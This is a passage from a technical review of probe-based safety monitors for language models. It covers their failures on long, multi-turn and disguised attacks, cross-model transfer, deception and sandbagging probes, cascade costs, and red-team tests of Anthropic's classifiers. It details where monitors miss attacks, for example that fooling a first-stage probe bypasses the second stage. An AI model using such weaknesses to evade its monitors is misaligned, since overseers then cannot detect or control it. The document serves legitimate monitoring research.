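| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 6.2% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 13.6% | 11% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 8.6% |
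| Attention | 0.0% | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15% | 0.4% | 31% | 45% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9% | 1% | 29% | 36% | 2.4% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 2.0% |

The published weighted errors are consistent with the separate error rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2, but the stated weight is 5. With a weight of 5, the attention probe's error would be 7.3% instead of 3.5%. The ranking of the two linear probes would also reverse, with errors of 12.3% for the mean probe and 8.5% for the moving-average probe. The separate rates are more useful for judging particular shifts because they don't depend on the weights.

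Attention and the linear mean do well on short attacks but miss almost all long ones, because ordinary tokens dilute the signal. Suppose the product $q \cdot h$ that sets the attention weights is 5 higher for one harmful token than for all the others. That token's share of the total weight in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

This share is 60% in a text of 100 tokens but 0.016% in one of 900,000 tokens. In a plain mean, the share is only $1/n$, even in a short text.

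Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but the maximum tends to rise with prompt length. If ordinary tokens had independent scores from N(0,1), the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 on average, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. A threshold suited to short prompts will therefore flag many ordinary long ones. MultiMax flags 0.3% of short ordinary requests and 7.8% of long ones. A version with twice as many learned directions flags 82% of the long ones.

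The rolling-attention probe combines the two ideas by taking an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then the maximum over all windows. Averaging ten independent scores with equal weights would reduce the highest background score from about 4.8 to about 1.5, while a harmful passage that fills the window would keep its full average score. The probe misses 3% of long attacks and flags 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, although it was trained without any long prompts. An ordinary attention probe does about as well when long prompts are added to its training data, but training then takes far more compute.

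The new pooling rule helps much less with the other shifts. Rolling attention misses 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 36% for the attention probe, even though both probes had multi-turn attacks in their training data. The two miss almost the same share of disguised attacks, at 42% and 43%. This makes sense because a disguise changes the signal in the tokens themselves, and no method of combining token scores can fully restore it.

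No detector was best on every test. The linear probe with a moving average misses 5% of multi-turn attacks, the lowest rate in the table, but it flags 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It may miss few attacks only because it gives high scores to all such conversations. The attention probe misses 88% of long attacks. It may fail to score them above harmless long prompts, or its scores may be lower on all long prompts. The results can't show which, since each rate comes from one threshold. The probe raises no false alarms on long prompts, so a lower threshold for them might catch some of the missed attacks. An AUC for long prompts alone would help to show how well the probe separates attacks from harmless prompts at that length.

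### Moving a detector to another model

When a company replaces its language model, the old probe may not fit the new one, because the activations can have a different number of coordinates. Matching dimensions don't help much, because each model arranges its coordinates in its own way during training. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, but when Bakker and Louizos applied probes from one directly to the other on question-answering tasks, the average AUC was 0.48, where 0.5 is chance level.

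Their solution is to describe a text by how close its activation is to those of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of text $x$ from all layers, joined into one long vector, and let $a_k$ be the $k$-th anchor. The probe receives the angles

$$r_k(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_k)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_k)\rVert}$$

With 300 anchors, a model of any size represents each text as 300 angles, one between the text's activation and each anchor's. If two models' activations differed only by a rotation, these angles would be identical. Moving the probe to a new model then requires running that model on the anchors, but no new labels. Between Llama and Mistral, this method raised the average AUC from 0.48 to 0.94.

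The results across six models varied with the dataset. The last two columns show results after transfer, with the source model chosen by its validation results on other models.

| Questions | AUC, same model | AUC, new model | Recall at 10% FPR, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.994 | 0.993 | 98.4% |
| MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 | 87.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 | 34.0% |

Bakker and Louizos note that recall shows larger losses than AUC does, especially on TruthfulQA. As a rough estimate, if the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, a fall in AUC from 0.891 to 0.731 would reduce recall at a 10% false-positive rate from about 68% to about 34%. A 10% false-positive rate is still much too high for most monitors.

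They summarise transfer by the share of the AUC above 0.5 that a probe keeps. This share averages 91% over six versions of these tasks, but it is only 59% for TruthfulQA in the table. Most of that loss comes from Llama-3.2-3B, where every transferred probe performs near chance although a probe trained on the model itself does well. This model also answers the fewest TruthfulQA questions correctly. Transfer was generally worse for models that were worse at the task, but a team without labels could not measure task performance and so would get no warning of poor transfer.

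Safety monitoring was harder than most of the questions. For unsafe answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 within the group of six models. On GPT-OSS-20B, which is outside the group, AUC was 0.575, with a standard error of 0.126. GPT-OSS gave unsafe answers only about 1.5% of the time, so each test set of 200 answers contained about three positives, too few to show whether the transfer failed. A separate test on predicting correct solutions to mathematics problems gave a clearer result. Transferred probes had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.79.

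Changing the instructions around a question can lower a probe's performance as much as changing the model. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the prompt to just the question and the possible answers, the AUC of ordinary probes fell by an average of 11 points and their recall by 24.

### Choosing the shifts in advance

Researchers should list the shifts they will test before training the detector, based on how the intended use differs from the training data. Trying ten shifts and reporting only the three on which the detector performed well shows very little. For each shift, the plan should name the dataset, the measure and the lowest acceptable result, such as 70% recall at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The threshold, layer and pooling rule should then stay fixed until all the results are in.

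Bakker and Louizos did part of this. They chose their probes and source models before using the labels of any outside model, and they reported the failure on mathematics as well as the successes.

Once researchers change a detector in response to its results on a shifted test set, that set becomes validation data. They then need to test the detector on another shift, preferably of a different kind, to find out whether the change helped in general. Kramár and colleagues kept their test distributions separate from the validation data for a similar reason. Their results show that validation data can be a poor guide to performance on a shift it doesn't contain. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another version was often much better on the test set.

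### A bad detector or a different concept?

A detector may fail on new data because the new texts are harder or because the activations do not contain the concept. Training a second probe on the new data tests both explanations. If the second probe also fails, a better direction would probably not have fixed the first. If it succeeds, as on GPT-OSS, the activations contain the information and the original probe did not use it.

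Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. In one, a model that has traded on inside information reports on the trade. In another, it answers a direct question about the trade. The third covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

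| Test data | AUC, trained on role-playing | AUC, trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, direct question | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations in each dataset clearly contain information that separates honest from deceptive answers. But the probes in the last column may also use shortcuts specific to their datasets, so some of the gap may not be a failure to detect deception.

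A shortcut in the training data could produce a gap like this. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within each class. In the training data, the class means differ by 2 on the first coordinate, which tracks deception, and by 4 on the second, which tracks a theatrical style. The best direction for a linear probe is $(2, 4)$, with an AUC of 0.999. If deceptive answers in the new data have no particular style, the class means there differ by only $(2, 0)$, and the AUC falls to 0.74. A probe that used only the first coordinate would score 0.92 on both datasets.

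Yoo and Skapars looked for such a subset of coordinates. They took the 100 main directions of variation in the role-playing data and used labels from each new dataset to pick the 8 to 15 that transferred best, but trained the probe's weights only on role-playing data. The AUC rose to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Because the selection needs labels from the target data, this method doesn't give a usable detector. But it shows that a probe can learn a direction from role-playing examples that works on other datasets, which suggests that the original probe transferred poorly because its direction was badly chosen, rather than because the concepts are unrelated.

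They then tried to choose directions without the new labels. A language model read the role-playing answers that scored highest and lowest along each direction and judged whether the contrast would generalise. A probe on the 19 directions it rated highest reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

The probe may also have done poorly on sandbagging because the datasets define deception differently, since a character lying to a customer is not the same as a model deliberately giving wrong answers on a test. To check, researchers could have annotators apply one written definition to texts from both datasets without knowing the original labels. If many labels change, the transfer test measured the difference in definitions as well as the quality of the probe. If the labels hold, researchers can train one probe on both datasets together. A single direction that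 does nearly as well on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone would suggest that the first detector was badly trained. If no single direction does, the detector should be given a narrower name that describes what it has been shown to detect, such as lying in role-play.

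## Memory and compute costs

A probe that catches fewer attacks than a prompted language model can still be the better choice if it takes a millionth of the compute to run. But a detector requires several kinds of resources, at different times.

| Cost | When a team pays it | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Once per concept | More examples |
| Collecting and storing activations | Once per model and dataset | More tokens and layers |
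| Training | Once per concept and model | More examples, more designs to try |
| Memory while serving | For as long as the detector runs | A larger detector |
| Computation | On every token the detector reads | A larger detector |
| Delay | On every request | Work that must finish before the user gets a reply |

Training a probe doesn't necessarily take much less compute than fine-tuning a model. McKenzie and colleagues took up to 2 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train their high-stakes probes, after collecting the activations. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for the same task took about 2 hours on a faster H100. A prompted classifier needs no training, so a probe saves money only if it handles enough requests. If a probe costs $5,000 more to develop than a prompt, and each check by a prompted model costs a tenth of a cent, the probe recovers the extra cost after five million requests.

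### Storing activations

Gemma-2-9B has a hidden size of 3,584, so one activation at 16-bit precision takes about 7 KB. Storing activations for 10,000 training texts of 500 tokens each takes 36 GB for one layer and 1.5 TB for all 42. A probe that reads only the last token of each text needs 72 MB for one layer. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

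Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk for probes that read a single layer, because researchers can then try new designs without running the language model again. For probes that read every layer, recomputing the activations during training can be easier.

At Gemma's hidden size, the activations from a single 900,000-token prompt would take up 6.5 GB per layer. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to an attention probe's training data, the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The added cost recurs with every training run, and a team may need many runs. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 designs in an automated search for better probes. Because of this cost, they wanted a probe that could handle long prompts after training only on short ones.

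### What a detector adds to Gemma-2-9B

A linear probe has one weight per coordinate, so on Gemma-2-9B it takes up about 7 KB. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or about 7,000 operations per token for the whole probe. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is about 18 billion for Gemma-2-9B.

An SAE is much larger. Its encoder, which computes latents from an activation, has 3,584 weights per latent, or 470 million weights for 131,072 latents. Detection doesn't need the decoder, which turns latents back into an activation.

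| Detector | Memory | Operations per token | Share of Gemma's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7 KB | 7,000 | 0.00004% |
| 128 JumpReLU latents | 0.9 MB | 0.9 million | 0.005% |
| Whole SAE encoder | 0.94 GB | 0.94 billion | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B reading the text again | 18 GB, or none if it shares the loaded model | 18 billion | 100% |

Running the encoder on fewer tokens reduces computation but not memory use. If the encoder runs only on the last token of a 200-token text, it adds about 0.03% to the computation but still takes up 0.94 GB.

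Whether a detector needs the whole encoder depends on how the SAE decides which latents are active. Let $u_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$ be the value of latent $j$ before that decision. A JumpReLU SAE compares it with a threshold $\theta_j$ that the latent learned in training, while a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values:

$$z_j^{\text{Jump}} = u_j\,\mathbf{1}[u_j > \theta_j], \qquad z_j^{\text{TopK}} = u_j\,\mathbf{1}[u_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}]$$

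Running a single JumpReLU latent takes the same compute as a linear probe, while running a single TopK latent requires computing all 131,072 values, because the latent is active only if its value is among the $k$ largest. For example, suppose three latents have values of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5, the first latent is active whatever the other values are. In a TopK SAE with $k = 2$, it is inactive, but it would become active if the 2.5 fell to 1.0. A team could give the TopK latent a fixed threshold and run it alone, but that would be a different detector and would need its own tests.

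Even with JumpReLU, finding the right latent usually means running the whole encoder over the labelled examples. That is a one-off cost.

### When the activations are free

These figures assume that Gemma-2-9B is already answering the user, so producing its activations takes no extra compute. If the probe reads a different model, the team has to run that model too. For example, Zhang and colleagues' honesty probes read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, although the agents ran on Gemini. Used as a monitor, such a probe would take about as much compute as prompting GLM-4.7-Flash directly. Scanning old conversations with a new probe would probably also require running the model again, because companies are more likely to keep the text, at a few bytes per token, than activations, at several kilobytes per token and layer.

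Some probes also require the model to process extra text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied ways for Anthropic to detect requests about biological weapons. For one probe, they follow the user's prompt with a question about whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads the question's last token. They estimate that processing this question takes about 3% of the main model's computation. The percentage is higher for shorter prompts, since 30 extra tokens add about 3% to a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 30% to one of 100.

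Prompted classifiers can reuse computation in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues count the compute their prompted Llama-3.3-70B uses to reread the whole conversation, because its prompt is formatted differently from the original conversation. They note that asking the question at the end of the original conversation could take less compute, but they don't know how it would affect accuracy. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues include a classifier of this kind as a baseline, and it should use about as much compute as their probe with the added question. A comparison that assumes a prompted classifier must reread the whole conversation may therefore greatly overstate how much compute a probe saves.

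### Delay

A detector that uses little compute can still slow down a reply. When the detector checks the prompt, adding a question for the main model delays the first word of the answer because the model has to process the question. A separate small classifier doesn't have to add any delay because it can run at the same time as the main model. When the detector checks the answer, a probe can score each token as the main model produces it, while a separate classifier is always at least one step behind.

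To do this, a probe must be able to update its score without rereading the text. Attention pooling seems unsuitable, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. But Kramár and colleagues show that the probe only has to remember its current score $A_n$ and the sum $Z_n$ of the unnormalised weights $e^{q \cdot h_t}$. For each new token,

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{q \cdot h_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{q \cdot h_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\big(v \cdot h_{n+1} - A_n\big)$$

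If the score is 1 and the weights so far sum to 2, a new token with an unnormalised weight of 2 and a value of 3 gets half the total weight and raises the score to 2. The memory and compute needed for each token stay the same however long the text is.

### How much cheaper are probes?

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore claim that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than language models with similar accuracy. A 1B model needs about 120,000 times as many operations as the probe, and Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8.5 million times as many. The estimate for the probe appears to be half what it should be, since an attention probe computes two dot products per token, but this makes no practical difference.

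The gap widens on long texts. A language model's attention modules compare each token with all earlier ones, so McKenzie and colleagues estimate the cost of reading $S$ tokens as

$$S\,(2N + 2mdS)$$

for a Llama model with $N$ parameters, $m$ layers and hidden size $d$. For Llama-3.3-70B, the second term adds less than 4% at 4,000 tokens, the longest texts in the study, so they ignore it. At about 107,000 tokens it equals the first term, and at 900,000 it would be more than eight times as large.

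Even a probe that reads every layer needs little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such a probe on Gemma-3-27B would need 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion to run Gemma-3-4B. They assume 46 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, but McKenzie and colleagues list 62 and 5,376 for the same model. With the larger values, the probe would need 667,000 operations per token, still about 12,000 times fewer than Gemma-3-4B needs.

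Kramár and colleagues report that probes for Gemini performed comparably to prompted classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This figure isn't directly comparable to the savings from the high-stakes probes, because Kramár and colleagues use the price of calling a language model, while McKenzie and colleagues count operations. Whether a probe is 10,000 or a million times cheaper should matter little to a monitoring team, since either makes its running cost negligible and frees money to check a few requests more carefully.

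### Two-stage systems

A two-stage system, or cascade, runs a probe on every request and consults a language model only on some of them. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, on the probe's score $s(x)$:

$$\text{decision}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

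If the probe costs $C_1$ per request, the language model costs $C_2$, and a share $f$ of requests falls between the thresholds, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every request to the language model. They then reassign requests to the probe in steps, working inward from both ends of the score range. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per language model call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some requests that the language model gets wrong.

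The paper's best combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower measured error than either alone. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all requests cost the same, the system would be about 12 or 33 times cheaper than running Flash on everything. The paper also mentions a two-stage system that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending Flash about 2% of inputs.

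McKenzie and colleagues instead send the language model only the texts whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the probe's score with the language model's. Using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the texts this way was as accurate as using it on all of them. The method typically cut compute by a factor of two to three when the language model was better than the probe, though no combination beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B run on every text.

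The median rule works on their data because half the texts are high-stakes, so the uncertain cases are near the middle. It would fail if positives were rare. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, the median score from detector A, described earlier, would be about the average score of a harmless message. The middle 10% of messages would then contain only 1.4% of attacks, while the top 10% would contain 76%, so sending the middle 10% to the language model would miss most attacks.

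### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has used separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, to block requests for help with biological, chemical or other weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version increased compute by 23.7%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for replacements that need less compute and reuse the main model's activations. They trained the replacements on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes.

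| Detector | Added computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean activation | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below the smallest classifier, which adds 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Between classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the last layer, retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) | Similar to a classifier that adds 25% |

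The figures are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. Performance here means the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic axis. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues preferred this to recall at a single false-positive rate, which they found too noisy.

Each detector was then used to select prompts to send to a classifier as large as the main model. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer, the system used less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the large classifier on every prompt, with no significant loss of performance. The probe did better than the retrained layer when the budget was below 5% of the main model's computation, because it leaves more of the budget for the large classifier. By the cost formula, a 5% budget is enough to send 4.9% of prompts to the large classifier with the probe, but only 0.75% with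 the retrained layer.

The main weakness of these results is that nobody had attacked the new detectors directly. In a two-stage system, an attacker who fools the probe also avoids the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested this on a later system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe runs on the activations throughout the exchange and sends suspicious cases to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe. On a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

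They paid people to search for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The table counts attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight.

| System | Relative compute | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
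| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The last system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving comes from the probe. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the larger classifier's compute to a third. Comparing the third and fourth rows gives a better idea of the probe's contribution. In the third row, the small classifier read every exchange, using a third as much compute on each as the larger one, which read only 10% of them. If the larger classifier's compute for reading every exchange is 1, the total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. In the fourth row, the probe uses almost no compute and 5.5% of exchanges are escalated, so the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth as much.

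Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also describe the last system as the most robust, but their data support this claim less well. One success in 198,000 attempts gives a 95% interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, and the rates of all the other systems fall within it. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. The results do show that adding a probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed without an obvious loss of security.

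### Comparing detectors of unequal cost

A plot of error against cost shows whether a more expensive detector is worth the money. Cost usually goes on a logarithmic axis because the values differ so much. Each detector is a point, but a two-stage system is a curve because changing its thresholds changes how often it calls the language model. Any detector that is both more expensive and less accurate than another can be ruled out. In the Gemini experiments, this ruled out Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage, because a system using the cheaper Flash had lower error at every cost.

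The same comparison works with recall at a fixed false-positive rate. These figures are invented:

| Detector | Cost, as a share of the main model | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.1% | 45% |
| Small classifier | 2% | 40% |
| Probe, then large classifier on 5% of requests | 5.1% | 60% |
| Large classifier on all requests | 100% | 62% |

With the probe available, there is no reason to use the small classifier. A team with a budget of 1% should use the probe alone, and one with a budget of 10% should add the large classifier as a second stage. Running the large classifier on everything takes 20 times more compute and adds only two points of recall. A team whose budget falls between two rows could choose at random which of the two systems handles each request. Kramár and colleagues warn that this helps attackers, who can repeat a request until it goes to the weaker system.

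Each point needs an error bar. In the Gemini plot, most of the 95% intervals overlap, so the data don't establish that the two-stage system is more accurate than Flash alone. The probe intervals show how much the result would change with another 100 random starting points, while the Flash intervals show the uncertainty from a limited number of test examples, because Flash has no such training step. The probe intervals leave out the uncertainty from limited test data, so they are probably too narrow. The lowest points on the curves may also slightly understate the error, because the researchers plotted test errors for a range of thresholds.

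If the budget $B$ is fixed, a team can add it to the earlier rule for choosing a threshold:

$$\max R \quad \text{subject to} \quad F \le \alpha, \quad C_1 + f\,C_2 \le B$$

The budget also determines which probe is the better first stage. If the probe can only allow a request or escalate it to the language model, the system can't catch any attack that the probe allows, so its recall is at most the probe's recall at the escalation threshold. When attacks are rare, the share of requests escalated is almost the same as the probe's false-positive rate. If the team escalates 10% of requests, detector B escalates 86% of attacks and detector A only 76%. At 50%, A escalates 98% and B 93%. A probe's recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a first stage.

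## Steering the model with the detected concept

So far, every comparison has used detectors only to read activations. Researchers can also add a detector's direction to the activations while the model generates text. If the model uses that direction to represent rivers, rivers should start to appear in its answers.

A direction steers well if moving the activations along it brings the concept into the output while the answer stays fluent and on task. Fluency and staying on task are necessary conditions because a large enough shift can change the output by turning it into gibberish.

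There are two common ways to push. Addition adds the same multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $w$ to every activation. Clamping holds the value of an SAE latent $j$ at a constant $c$, which amounts to adding the difference between $c$ and the latent's current value $z_j$:

$$h' = h + \alpha w \;\;\text{(addition)}, \qquad h' = h + (c - z_j)\,v_j \;\;\text{(clamping)}$$

Here $v_j$ is the latent's decoder direction, which can differ from the encoder direction used for detection. Suppose $\alpha$ and $c$ are both 10. On a token where the latent is at 0, addition and clamping both add $10v_j$. On a token where the latent is already at 8, addition still adds $10v_j$, but clamping adds only $2v_j$.

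### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench tests steering on the same 500 concepts per layer as detection. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sample ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of requests for testing chatbots. The steered Gemma model answers each instruction at 14 different strengths, in at most 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then acts as a judge and gives every answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2:

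- The concept score $c$ measures how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- The instruct score $i$ measures how closely the answer relates to the instruction.
- The fluency score $f$ measures how natural the text is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them is zero:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen asked a model how to say "good evening" in French while clamping a latent for alcohol. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score, which is the harmonic mean, is 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a latent for China clamped instead, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. This answer got 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1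 for fluency, so its overall score is 0, whereas the ordinary mean would be 1.

The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three subscores before averaging over answers, and this order also matters. Suppose half of a method's answers ignore the concept and score (0, 2, 2), while the other half ignore the instruction and score (2, 0, 2). The average subscores are 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. But no answer meets all three conditions, so every answer's overall score is 0, and the average is also 0.

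The best steering strength differs between concepts. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering lowered the instruct score for every method. The concept score generally rose with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. They therefore chose a strength for each method and concept using five of the ten instructions, and reported the score on the other five so that the choice wouldn't inflate the result.

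### Good detectors that steer badly

The table shows each method's average detection AUC and average steering score, which can range from 0 to 2. PCA uses the direction in which the positive examples' activations vary most.

| Method | Detection AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
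| SAE latent chosen with training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The logistic probe, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 detect concepts almost equally well, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. If every successful answer scored 1, the probe's score would mean about one success in ten answers. The probe steers no better than PCA, which is a poor detector. Across the eight methods that both read and alter activations, including two not shown here, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is only 0.29.

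Choosing SAE latents by their AUC on labelled texts gave much better detectors but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. A large gain in AUC therefore need not improve steering, though the drop is too small to show that good detectors are worse at steering.

ReFT-r1 probably scores high because of how it is trained. Training adds its direction to the model's activations and adjusts that direction to make the answers in the positive examples more likely. The logistic probe is trained only to separate the examples, so its training doesn't reward directions that affect the model's output.

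In the prompting row, the AUC comes from the prompted classifier, and the steering score comes from a separate method. For steering, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction to Gemma.

Some of the probe's weakness may come from the experiment's settings. Wu and colleagues tuned the trained detectors, including ReFT-r1, on detection AUC rather than steering, so this choice alone doesn't explain why ReFT-r1 steers so much better than the probe. They also set each direction's steering strengths as multiples of its highest score on the detection texts. A direction that avoids noisy coordinates tends to have a smaller range of scores, so the same multiples would push the activations less far. If the multiples didn't go high enough, the probe would have looked weaker than it is.

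### The direction of the detector and the direction of the signal

There is also a mathematical reason why a good detector might steer badly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe it for brain recordings with two channels. The first measures a brain signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second measures only the disturbance:

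$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The best detector subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But the signal changes only the first channel, so the signal's direction is $(1, 0)$.

In a language model, the channels could be two coordinates of an activation, with $s$ as the concept and $d$ as the formality of the text. Moving along $(1, 0)$ adds only the concept, while moving along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second coordinate, which later layers might treat as a change in formality.

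A second example from Haufe and colleagues lets us calculate how large the side effect can be. The class means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$. Within each class, the two channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear detector has weights $(1, 2)$, so it weights the second channel twice as heavily as the first, even though the second channel's mean is the same in both classes.

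| Direction | AUC | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, $(1, 0)$ | 0.982 | 45% |
| Best detector, $(1, 2)$ | 0.999 | 94% |

The class means are 3 apart, so a push of length 3 along the signal direction moves the average negative exactly onto the average positive. A push of the same length along the detector's direction moves the second channel by 2.7, or about seven standard deviations. Such values would almost never have occurred in training, so the model's output could easily become incoherent.

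Haufe and colleagues propose a way to recover the signal direction from a linear detector. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, a brain-imaging study that uses it, gives the formula as

$$a = \Sigma_x w$$

where $w$ is the detector's weights and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data. In the example, assuming equally many texts in each class, this gives

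$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight on the second channel disappears. Difference-in-means gives the same direction without the conversion, because a disturbance unrelated to the class has the same average in both classes.

This could explain why difference-in-means steers better than the logistic probe in AxBench, but the benchmark doesn't test the explanation. Researchers could test it by converting the probes' weights with the formula and steering with the converted weights. If the converted probes still scored about 0.1, the cause would have to be something else. The explanation also doesn't account for why difference-in-means scores less than half as much as ReFT-r1.

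The signal direction will not necessarily steer better, because later layers may have learned to subtract the disturbance. In the first example, a push of length 1 along the detector's direction, $(1, -1)$, changes $x_1 - x_2$ by 1.41, while the same push along the signal direction, $(1, 0)$, changes it by 1. If later layers use that difference, the detector's direction affects the concept more, though it also changes the second coordinate.

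The closest experimental test comes from image models. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted concepts into images, for instance by printing a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions or brightening X-rays of hands. They measured each concept's true direction by comparing activations with and without it. In every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the weights of a linear classifier separated the images better than the difference between the class means did, but the difference between the means was closer to the true direction.

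The comparison partly guarantees that result, because the average change between paired images is itself a difference of means. The result shows that the two directions can differ considerably in trained networks, but not that this difference explains how well each one steers a language model.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench underrated SAEs because it used latents that respond to a concept in the input, which are often not the ones that make a model write about it.

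To find the tokens that a latent promotes, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that Gemma uses to turn its last activation into next-token scores. This technique is called the logit lens. They keep the top 20 tokens and calculate two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that are also among its top 20.
- The output score is how much more likely a top-20 token becomes when they amplify the latent.

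For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the top-20 token with the best rank $r$ among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. If $p$ is its probability, the score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

If amplifying a latent for hair makes "hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, and all 20 tokens were very unlikely before, the output score is about 0.8. Calculating the score takes no labelled examples and only one extra run of the model per latent.

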